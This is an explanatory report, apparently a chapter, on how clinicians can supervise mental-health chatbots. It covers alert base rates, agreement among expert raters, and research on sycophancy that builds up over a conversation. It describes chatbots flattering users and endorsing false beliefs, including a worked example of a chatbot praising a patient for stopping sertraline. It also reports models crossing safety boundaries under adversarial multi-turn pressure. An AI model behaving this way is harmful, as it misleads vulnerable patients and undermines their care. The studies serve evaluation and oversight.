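Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, gave hospitals a model that repeatedly scored inpatients' risk of sepsis. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, who worked outside the company, tested the model on patients at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 of the stays (18%).

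Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so 12% of the alerts were true. With seven false alerts for every true one, staff would have had reason to stop responding. The model also missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total, so even staff who responded to every alert would have received no warning about most patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. In 2022 the company released a revised version with a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The Michigan figures are therefore historical and don't measure the accuracy of current versions. They still show why a clinic should test a detector on its own patients before relying on the developer's results.

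### How many chatbot alerts would be true

The rarity of suicide creates a further difficulty for alerts about it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector assesses each user once a week with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, meaning that it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of people without the problem.

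Among 100,000 users, 150 show these signs, and the detector flags 135 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850, or about 999 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, is

135 / (135 + 999) ≈ 12%

This happens to match the sepsis model's figure, although the assumed detector is far more accurate. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would increase the value only to 13%, while raising its specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 57% by eliminating most of the false alerts.

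An alert that is correct 12% of the time may still be worth having, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely as the average user to be showing signs of suicidal intent. Whether the alert is worth acting on depends on the response. Showing a crisis line's number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending police to their homes could do serious harm.

The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, rises where the problem is more common. If 1% of a clinic's patients express suicidal intent in a given week, 48% of the same detector's alerts are true, and at 5% the share is 83%. But specificity may fall in such a clinic, because people in treatment for depression write about hopelessness and past attempts, which a detector can easily mistake for present intent. If specificity dropped to 90%, the share of true alerts at 5% would be 32%.

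The workload also depends on what the detector assesses. Take a psychologist with 60 patients who each write to the chatbot every night and send 20 messages a session. Suppose that three of the patients express suicidal intent that week, each in one message. Keep sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 99%, whether the software gives a verdict on each patient, each session or each message:

| Unit assessed | Verdicts per week | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
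|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, once a week | 60 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Session | 420 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 39% |
| Message | 8,400 | 2.7 | 84 | 3% |

If each alert takes 20 minutes to read and follow up, the three arrangements need about one hour, a little over two hours, and 29 hours a week. An advertised specificity of 99% is therefore of little use unless the supplier explains whether the figure refers to patients, sessions or messages. Grouping a patient's alerts would reduce interruptions, but the psychologist would still have to find the important message among them.

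Some of the 60 patients would probably trigger more false alerts than others. A patient with a dark sense of humour might trigger one most nights, and the psychologist would soon learn to dismiss her alerts, which would usually be reasonable but would be dangerous if she meant what she said. Hospitals have had a similar problem with wearable sensors that monitor vital signs continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found predominantly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting, and some staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

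### Harm that never triggers an alert

Measures that reduce alert fatigue help only with alerts that appear. Suppose the chatbot used by the woman on sertraline scores each of her messages for danger from 0 to 100 and notifies her psychologist when a message scores 80 or more. Her complaint about tiredness scores 15, the skipped doses 40, and the news that she has stopped the tablets 55. No message reaches 80, so the psychologist receives no alert. The prescribing software at her family doctor's practice may not produce an alert either, because it checks new orders and she has not asked for one.

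Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch her remark about skipped doses, but it would also flag every patient who forgets a pill. A separate rule for stopping medication would be better, since stopping is a definite event that software can look for. Some gradual harms contain no such event. If a chatbot agrees with a patient slightly more each week, every message may score 10, and no threshold on single messages will separate that patient from those who are doing well. Detecting this kind of harm requires software that tracks how the conversation changes over time.

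A clinic that discovers a harm late can check its alert log to see whether a clinician dismissed a correct warning or the software never gave one. If a clinician dismissed a warning, the clinic should look at how many false ones surrounded it. If there was no warning, closer attention to alerts would not have helped, and a lower alert threshold could overwhelm the clinician with false alerts without revealing the pattern behind the harm.

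## Whether clinicians recognise harm when they see it

A psychologist who carefully reads a transcript in which a chatbot praises a user for skipping doses still has to decide whether the praise is dangerous, clumsy or kind, and a colleague might decide differently. Researchers have studied this judgement by asking several clinicians to rate the same chatbot replies. Older studies have examined whether therapists can tell which of their own clients are getting worse.

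### How to read a measure of agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how much independent raters agree on the same material beyond what chance would produce. Simple percentage agreement overstates it when most of the material is harmless. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 replies and each flags ten, but they have only five flagged replies in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 replies, yet each did not flag half of the replies the other flagged.

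Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Two people who each flagged 10% of replies at random would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. The two clinicians disagreed on 10%, so their alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

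The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + remaining error)

By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Like alpha, the ICC depends on the material as well as the raters. If nearly all the replies are about equally good, the ICC can be low even when the clinicians give similar scores.

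An ordinary correlation is a weaker test of agreement than either measure. If one clinician always scores a reply one point below another, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly but never match. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains and tests therapy chatbots, reports alpha alongside correlations for this reason. It also drops two aspects of therapy quality on which its human raters agreed too little. That makes the remaining scores more dependable, but the chatbots get no training on the aspects that experts find hardest to judge.

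### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Each reply answered a single invented message, with no longer conversation, about a problem such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking or ADHD. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

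Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, to 0.295, for active listening. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. For all factors combined it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

A clinic could average several clinicians' scores, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

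k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The overall figure rises to 0.525 with three psychiatrists, and it would take nine to reach 0.75. Few clinics could spare nine psychiatrists to read a transcript. Jafari and colleagues also object that an average of conflicting views may not match any psychiatrist's clinical judgement.

Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations, by a marginal amount, although the paper emphasises replies about suicide and self-harm. The average deviation was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Most scores were also high. The three psychiatrists' averages for severity of harm were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable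 harm. The low ICCs on harm may therefore be partly due to a shortage of clearly dangerous replies, and a set with more bad replies might have produced better agreement.

No such explanation works for the chatbot's statement of its limits, where alpha was −0.203. Psychiatrist C scored 332 of the 360 replies at 2, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored at 4. A simpler scale would not have helped. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) reduces five-point ratings to "inadequate" (1–2) and "adequate" (3–5), and A and C would still have disagreed about nearly every reply on that scale.

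In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained what they had been looking for. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most that could not. B worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. C stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances. On limits, C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion would only produce a false consensus.

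This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so we can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of personal habit. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so we also don't know how often they would change their own ratings if they repeated the task later.

The scores also match the interviews less closely than the paper suggests. The paper treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, but on its rubric a higher score means a safer reply. By that rubric, C rated the replies less harmful than anyone else did, and B, who talked about warmth and engagement, rated them the most harmful.

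The rubric may also explain more of the disagreement about limits than the paper acknowledges. To score 4, a reply had to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI met only one of these requirements, and A and C weighed the two differently. If the form had asked separately whether the reply identified itself as an AI and whether it recommended professional help, A and C would probably have given the same answers, though they would still have disagreed about whether a missing reminder matters.

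A larger group of clinicians also agreed poorly on single replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was in individual exchanges. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.31.

### Panels that agreed more

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, obtained a much better result. They were testing VERA-MH, a safety evaluation for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Language models played ten kinds of user, from no risk to immediate risk, in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Each conversation had up to 20 turns. Three clinicians, from a group of six, read each one and judged whether the chatbot:

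- detected possible risk
- asked about it
- guided the user to human care
- held a supportive conversation
- respected the limits of an AI

The clinicians rated each of these as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. They worked from a form with 30 specific items. For example, they rated a chatbot "high potential for harm" on asking about risk if it never asked a clear question about safety when the user hinted at suicide. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

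All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 judgements (75%). In the most common kind of disagreement, which was also the most serious, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". Based on the published counts, this happened in about 7% of the judgements. This is partly because the worst single item determines the rating, so two clinicians who differ on one item can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

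*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each, against 22 criteria that covered suicide, abuse, eating disorders, diagnosis, medication and emotional dependence. They decided whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. Agreement among the three, measured by alpha, was 0.55. In 46 of 658 cases, or 7%, the three clinicians gave three different answers. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, which also offered four options, that happened once in 450 cases.

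The fairest comparison uses the same measure for all three panels:

| Source | Material | What clinicians judged | Clinicians | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 single replies on many mental health problems | Eight general qualities, scored 1 to 5 | Three psychiatrists with different specialties | 0.15 |
| Mock and colleagues | 30 conversations with simulated teenagers on many problems | Whether each of 22 specific criteria applied and, if so, how well the chatbot met it | Ten, from varied specialties and settings | 0.55 |
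| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations about suicide risk | Five areas, through 30 specific items | Six from one company | 0.77 |

An obvious explanation is that clinicians agree more when they read whole conversations and apply concrete criteria. The results on suicide support the part about criteria. Suicide was among the most disputed subjects for the three psychiatrists, yet the six clinicians agreed well about it, so the subject itself doesn't make agreement impossible. The two groups answered different questions, and it is easier to agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts than on how empathetic it was.

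But the clinicians who reviewed the teenagers' conversations also had whole conversations and specific criteria, which they had refined over 11 rounds of review, and their alpha was still below Krippendorff's threshold. Some of the shortfall is probably statistical, because most criteria did not apply to most conversations, and when one answer dominates, a few disagreements lower alpha a great deal. The rest may reflect what Mock and colleagues describe as real differences in judgement about when a criterion applies. The clinicians also struggled to tell a partly met criterion from a missed one, and disagreed about how actively a chatbot should ask about risk when asking might introduce worries the teenager did not have.

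The way the study was run also contributed to the higher figure. The six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the evaluation, had trained together, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues, who are also employees with equity in the company, acknowledge that shared habits and risk policies may have inflated agreement. The conversations also varied widely in quality, with 31% of ratings at best practice and 24% at high potential for harm, which makes a high alpha easier to reach.

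No study has isolated the effect of the rubric or of how much of the conversation clinicians see. A useful experiment would have the same clinicians rate the same conversations with both a general and a specific rubric, with half of them seeing only the final reply. The case for concrete criteria is reasonably good. The case for showing whole conversations rests mostly on the argument that some failures cannot be seen in a single reply, and Jafari and colleagues point out that a longer conversation could give experts more to disagree about.

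### Agreement and accuracy

Clinicians can agree with one another and still be wrong. If a company trains its staff to regard giving a crisis line's number as best practice, they will agree about every reply that includes one, whether or not the number helps anybody. The conversations in all these studies were simulated, so there were no patient outcomes to check the clinicians' judgements against.

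Disagreement between clinicians limits how accurate they can be. When two clinicians give different answers to a question with one right answer, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share a of cases, their average accuracy is therefore at most (1 + a)/2. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, any two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, so on average they were right in at most 91.5% of cases. Their agreement doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because they could all have made the same mistakes.

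One of the three psychiatrists doubted that there was a right answer: "There's no blood test for a good response." Whether a reply helped depends on who received it and what that person did over the following months, and the raters could see neither. Research on psychotherapy comes closer to testing accuracy, because it can compare therapists' impressions with how their clients fared.

### Therapists and clients who get worse

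Between 5% and 10% of psychotherapy clients end up worse than they began. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known study of whether therapists can predict this. *Clinicians’ prediction and recall of therapeutic interventions* (Castonguay, Janis and colleagues, 2017) gives that study's main figures. Forty trainees and licensed professionals predicted how treatment would end for 550 clients. They expected three clients to finish worse off. Forty clients did, including only one of the three they had identified.

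The therapists therefore identified one of the 40 clients who deteriorated, a sensitivity of 2.5%. (Three of 550 is about 0.5%, but Castonguay and colleagues misprint it as .01%, as does *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, a study of feedback to therapists.) A questionnaire with decision rules identified every client who had deteriorated by the end of treatment.

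Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients (92.5%), but predicting that no client would deteriorate would have been right for 510.

That comparison also suggests a defence of the therapists. When about 7% of clients deteriorate, even a worrying client may be more likely than not to finish no worse, so a therapist can be uneasy about ten clients and still be right not to predict deterioration for any one of them. A fairer test would ask therapists to rank their clients by risk. But therapists who act only when they firmly expect deterioration would still not act on their unease.

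A later study, *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010), examined whether therapists noticed deterioration that had already happened. It used records from a US university counselling centre where clients completed a symptom questionnaire before each session. The researchers read therapists' notes from 70 sessions at which a client's score was reliably worse than at the first appointment. Only 15 of the notes (21%) mentioned that the client was worse. They then read notes from 41 cases in which the deterioration should have been easier to notice, because the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, more than twice the threshold for a reliable change. Of these notes, 13 (32%) mentioned it.

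Therapists can notice deterioration without writing it down, and Hatfield and colleagues give this too little weight. In the original 70 cases, 41 notes made no comment on the client's progress. If half of those therapists had noticed the deterioration, the true detection rate would have been about 50%. Only eight notes were plainly wrong, recording improvement or no change. Six more gave the client's score without comment. The therapists had access to the scores, although they often entered them after the session. The study is better evidence that therapists fail to record deterioration than that they fail to notice it, but a supervisor who relies on the notes will miss unrecorded deterioration whether or not the therapist noticed.

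Later work has mostly produced similar findings. Castonguay and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Salisbury in which clinicians treating children and adolescents did not predict that any of their clients would deteriorate. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* cites findings that therapists are less likely than their patients to identify a treatment failure. Overconfidence may contribute, since most therapists consider themselves more effective than average, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy.

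Therapists can predict some aspects of treatment. In their own small study of seven therapists and 30 clients, Castonguay and colleagues found that after the third session, therapists could predict fairly well which techniques they would use with a particular client. But the therapists chose those techniques themselves, and they also reported later which ones they had used.

The more serious objection is that the questionnaire used to identify deterioration can be wrong. Experts in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* agreed that a short-term rise in symptoms can be part of successful therapy, for instance when a client starts to face something painful. Some therapists whose notes did not mention a worse score may therefore have seen the change and rightly thought it unimportant. The questionnaire can also miss harm. In *Deterioration in mental health*, a study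 of patients' own accounts, deterioration involved a sense of depletion and trouble with everyday functioning that symptom scores alone do not capture. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they do not explain why therapists foresaw only one case in 40 when they had been asked specifically about a client's condition at the end of treatment.

These therapists met each client in person, usually for several sessions, and could hear a flat voice or see that someone had lost weight. A psychologist who reads a chatbot transcript has less information, but may be more willing to recognise harm, because it is easier to admit that a chatbot is failing a patient than that one's own treatment is. Nobody has tested whether that makes up for the missing information.

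### Which judgements clinicians can make dependably

Clinicians are most dependable when judging whether something happened, such as whether a chatbot changed the subject after a user wrote that she intended to kill herself tonight, supplied a suicide method, or claimed to be a licensed therapist. Two attentive readers should rarely disagree about such cases. The best evidence that they rarely do is the agreement Bentley and colleagues found, though their clinicians were trained colleagues and the users were simulated. The clinicians agreed less when one rating combined several questions. For example, 34% of judgements were not unanimous on guidance to human care, which covered crisis lines, encouragement to see a professional and obstacles to getting help.

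Clinicians still disagree about how much validation is too much, how firmly a chatbot should push a reluctant user towards help, and how often it should repeat that it is an AI. They also disagree about whether a vague remark is a sign of risk, which is a problem for supervision because patients often hint before they say anything outright.

Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between experts as a reason for closer review, which requires at least two readers. A psychologist who works alone cannot know whether an equally competent colleague would have called the same reply dangerous.

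A clinic can write review questions about whether specific things happened. For the woman on sertraline, reviewers could record whether she mentioned missing doses and whether the chatbot told her to contact her prescriber. Two psychologists would probably give the same answers, and the second answer would expose the problem without their having to judge how warm the praise was. But a chatbot could pass this check by congratulating her on listening to her body and adding a line about consulting her doctor, and reviewers would still have to judge whether that line made the reply safe.

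## Sycophancy that grows within a conversation

Whether a line about consulting a doctor makes the chatbot's praise safe depends partly on the replies before it.

### Five acceptable replies

Suppose that, on the evening she mentions her skipped doses, the woman on sertraline first writes that she has been exhausted for weeks and blames the tablets. The chatbot replies that tiredness is a known side effect of sertraline and that it sounds draining, which is true and kind. She adds that her family doctor told her to give the drug more time, and that she felt brushed off. The chatbot replies that it hurts to feel unheard and that her concerns deserve attention. Many therapists would say something similar.

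She then writes that she forgot her tablets over the weekend and woke on Sunday with more energy than she had felt in a month. The chatbot calls this a useful observation that a ten-minute appointment can easily miss. When she decides that the tablets must be the cause, it replies that her conclusion makes sense given the timing. Finally, she writes that she knew it all along. The chatbot agrees, praises her for listening to her body, and suggests telling her doctor what she has learned.

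A reviewer could defend each of these replies. The last one even mentions the doctor, and anyone who reads it alone may assume that the earlier replies examined the evidence, which they didn't. Tiredness is also a common symptom of depression, and one good Sunday is weak evidence about a drug. The chatbot never asked whether the tiredness began before the tablets, and never warned that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. A single reply could reasonably leave these points out, but all five did, and over the evening the chatbot came to treat a possible side effect as the established cause of the tiredness.

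### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy starts in training. Developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of what people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed such comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs. They sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

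OpenAI saw this effect in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests and user trials looked good.

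The conversation then adds to the tendency. A language model generates each reply from all the text so far, including the user's account and its own earlier replies. By the fifth reply to the woman on sertraline, that text contains four replies that lean towards her theory and nothing about depression as a cause of tiredness, so another reply that leans the same way fits best.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how a patient's framing affects a model's accuracy. They tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1,273 cases from US medical licensing questions. A simulated patient presented each case over three rounds of conversation, and the model then chose one of four answers. When the patient gave a balanced account, accuracy stayed within six percentage points of the model's score on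 the written cases. When the patient held to a wrong self-diagnosis and stressed whatever fitted it, accuracy fell by 7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 39 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo).

Conversation alone therefore reduced accuracy only a little, and most of the loss came from the framing. Some of that loss may not be sycophancy, because the biased patients played down facts that pointed away from their belief, which would also mislead a human doctor. Zuo and colleagues found that more than a third of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief. But each question had three wrong answers, so a random error would match it a third of the time, and the fall in accuracy is the stronger evidence.

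### When the failures appear

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that first correctly directs a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. In October 2025, the company reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as especially difficult. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard, so this figure is hard to compare with outside tests.

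Outside researchers usually have one language model play the user while another model replies. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy. In its running example, a team leader wants the chatbot to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, and the simulated user adapts to what the chatbot writes. An LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations against a written rubric, then rates the whole conversation and quotes the sentence that most clearly shows any failure.

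Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 and 27.4% for GPT-6-Astra to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About two-thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that removing one clause would have fixed the reply. Only 6% of the quoted sentences came from the first reply. The share rose with every reply, reaching 31% in the fifth, and the last two replies together contained 57% to 63%, depending on the instructions the models had received. Later failures were also more often severe, with 28% to 31% rated severe in the third to fifth replies, compared with 14% in the first.

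Sycophancy starts earlier than these figures indicate, because the clearest failure often follows a subtler one. In the sertraline example, a judge would probably quote the fifth reply, but in the third the chatbot had already begun to treat the patient's theory as evidence.

Longer conversations with simulated patients showed a similar pattern. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 patients with problems such as panic disorder, addiction and paranoia. GPT-5.2 played them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary that the researchers had set for that patient, which happened in about 88% of cases. On average, the chatbot crossed it at turn 9.21 when the patient's distress rose along a planned path, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the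 chatbot's weak points.

About half the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling a frightened person that they will definitely be fine. Any clinician who reads such a reply can spot the promise, but one who reads only the first few replies will often stop before reaching it. The 88% does not estimate what happens to real patients, because each profile contained a plan for pushing the chatbot into a breach, and GPT-5.2 wrote the profiles, played the patients and judged the replies.

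### More chances to fail, or weaker resistance

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more opportunities to fail, so total failures would rise with length even if its resistance never weakened. The longest of these sycophancy tests helps to separate this effect from weakening resistance. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who firmly believes something false and offers a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype. They counted a model as having collapsed if it asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

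Within five turns, collapse rates ranged from 0% to 57%, depending on the model and the type of question. Within 25 turns, they ranged from 20% to 97%. The four commercial models had these rates:

| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
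| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that these models got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, though a human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 turns.

If GPT-5.6 Terra had the same 25% chance of collapsing on false facts in every block of five turns, the formula for catching a rare failure would predict a 76% chance of collapse within 25 turns (1 − 0.75^5). Tang and colleagues observed 65%. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also finished below the prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro weakened early, reaching 93% within ten turns when a constant chance predicts 76%. For the other three models, repeated opportunity alone could account for the rise on false facts. This does not prove that their resistance held steady, because the questions on which a model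 gives in most easily drop out first, leaving the harder ones.

An experiment that changes one reply gives better evidence that agreement builds on itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose clinicians agreed poorly on single exchanges, built an audit called SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking validation or permission for something risky. These users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and an LLM judge rated how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10. The ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis.

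The researchers then took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 and continued the conversation twice, once with that reply and once with a safer version. After the safer version, the chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower, and this benefit did not fade significantly over five turns. One bad reply therefore makes later ones only slightly worse, so much of the risk must come from other sources, including what the user keeps writing. When the researchers rewrote the user's message to be calmer, the chatbot's next reply also became less concerning.

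Earlier concessions may matter more under hostile pressure. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that the share of safe replies from three freely downloadable models fell from 85–100% at first to 15–44% after about fifty replies, even though the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful.

### What kind of pressure works

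In medicine, simply insisting on a false claim can be more effective at getting a model to endorse it than offering false evidence. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five downloadable models and 500 consumer health questions. The user made a false claim in the first message in half the trials (single-turn) and only after the model had answered in the other half (multi-turn). When users offered no evidence, the models endorsed the claim in 1.99% of single-turn trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials.

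"Multi-turn" here means a single challenge, so the experiment measures sudden reversal, not gradual drift. The two rates also count slightly different events, because the multi-turn rate includes only conversations that began with a correct answer. *SycEval*, an earlier study with questions from the same collection, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first, so the difference may depend on the models or the wording.

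Fake evidence had opposite effects in the two kinds of trial. Several invented sources in the first message raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but in a later challenge they lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two of the models and found that more of it dealt with the user's claims and evidence when these came as a challenge. This may be because a model that has already answered the question can concentrate on checking the citation. If so, a patient who only repeats that the doctor is wrong may persuade the model more often than one who cites a bogus article, and a reviewer who watches for dubious sources will miss those cases.

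Emotional appeals appear to be even more effective. In the 25-turn test, the model's position weakened in 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0% to 25.6% for other approaches. The simulated user chose when to try each approach, so timing may explain part of the gap. Distressed patients make emotional appeals without trying to manipulate the software.

Sycophancy also varies by topic. Pulipaka and colleagues found it in 57% of conversations about family, friends and social life, 40% of those about health, finance or law, and 30% of those about science and technology. They suggest that technical subjects give a model facts to rely on. Reviewers also have fewer facts to rely on when the topic is personal, because a psychologist can look up a maximum dose but may know a patient's husband only from her descriptions.

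Patients also tend to argue their side without asking for an opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, most of them contested. Each model discussed each topic over five turns with a user who supported a claim, one who opposed it, and one who was undecided. A model was sycophantic on a topic if it endorsed the claim to the supporter and rejected it to the opponent. The median rate was 50% when users asked for the model's opinion and 79% when they only argued. A clinician reading one patient's transcript cannot make this comparison, because the transcript doesn't show what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view.

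### Chatbots that hold firm or recover

Some models resisted well. When users argued, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 7.9% of the topics. Kimi K2 was sycophantic on 23.7%, a lower rate than when users asked it directly. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that training can reduce the problem. In the medical experiment, GPT-OSS-120B endorsed fewer than 1% of the false claims, whether they came first or later, although it also served as the judge.

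Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 810 conversations into four patterns, using a statistical method that groups similar curves. In low-risk conversations, the ratings hardly rose. In gradual escalation, they rose slowly over many turns. In early escalation, they jumped after the first turn and stayed high. In recovery, they rose and then fell. The researchers set the number of groups at four, so the patterns are convenient descriptions, not natural types. The low-risk and recovery patterns show that a chatbot can stay safe or return to safety while a simulated user tries to provoke it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

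Instructions can also reduce sycophancy, but they sometimes cause other failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the share of conversations in which it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings, or overrode their choices, rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy cut GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% with no such failures. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The remaining sycophancy was just as concentrated in the later replies.

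These failure rates may be too high. Most of the simulated users were told to keep pushing, whereas a real patient may accept the first correction, and Pulipaka and colleagues favored scenarios that had already produced a failure in an earlier test. The rates could also be too low, because half an hour of chat can contain far more than five replies. Clinicians rated 80% of the SIM-VAIL exchanges as at least broadly plausible, and reviewers at the mental health company Grow Therapy found sycophancy in real use. The LLM judges in FIGS and SIM-VAIL agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which is a modest standard because clinicians often agree poorly.

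A clinic also can't find out what a chatbot told a patient by asking it the same questions again. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios received the same verdict every time.

### What a reviewer can see

No study appears to have given clinicians the same chatbot conversation as an excerpt, a summary, a last page and a full transcript, and compared what they caught. The effect of each format is therefore an inference, mostly from where failures occurred in simulations. In the five-reply conversations of Pulipaka and colleagues, with the models' ordinary instructions, a reviewer would have had the clearest failure in view this often:

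| What the reviewer reads | Clearest failure included |
|---|---|
| First reply | 6% |
| One reply picked at random | 20% |
| First two replies | 23% |
| Last two replies | 57% |
| All five replies | 100% |

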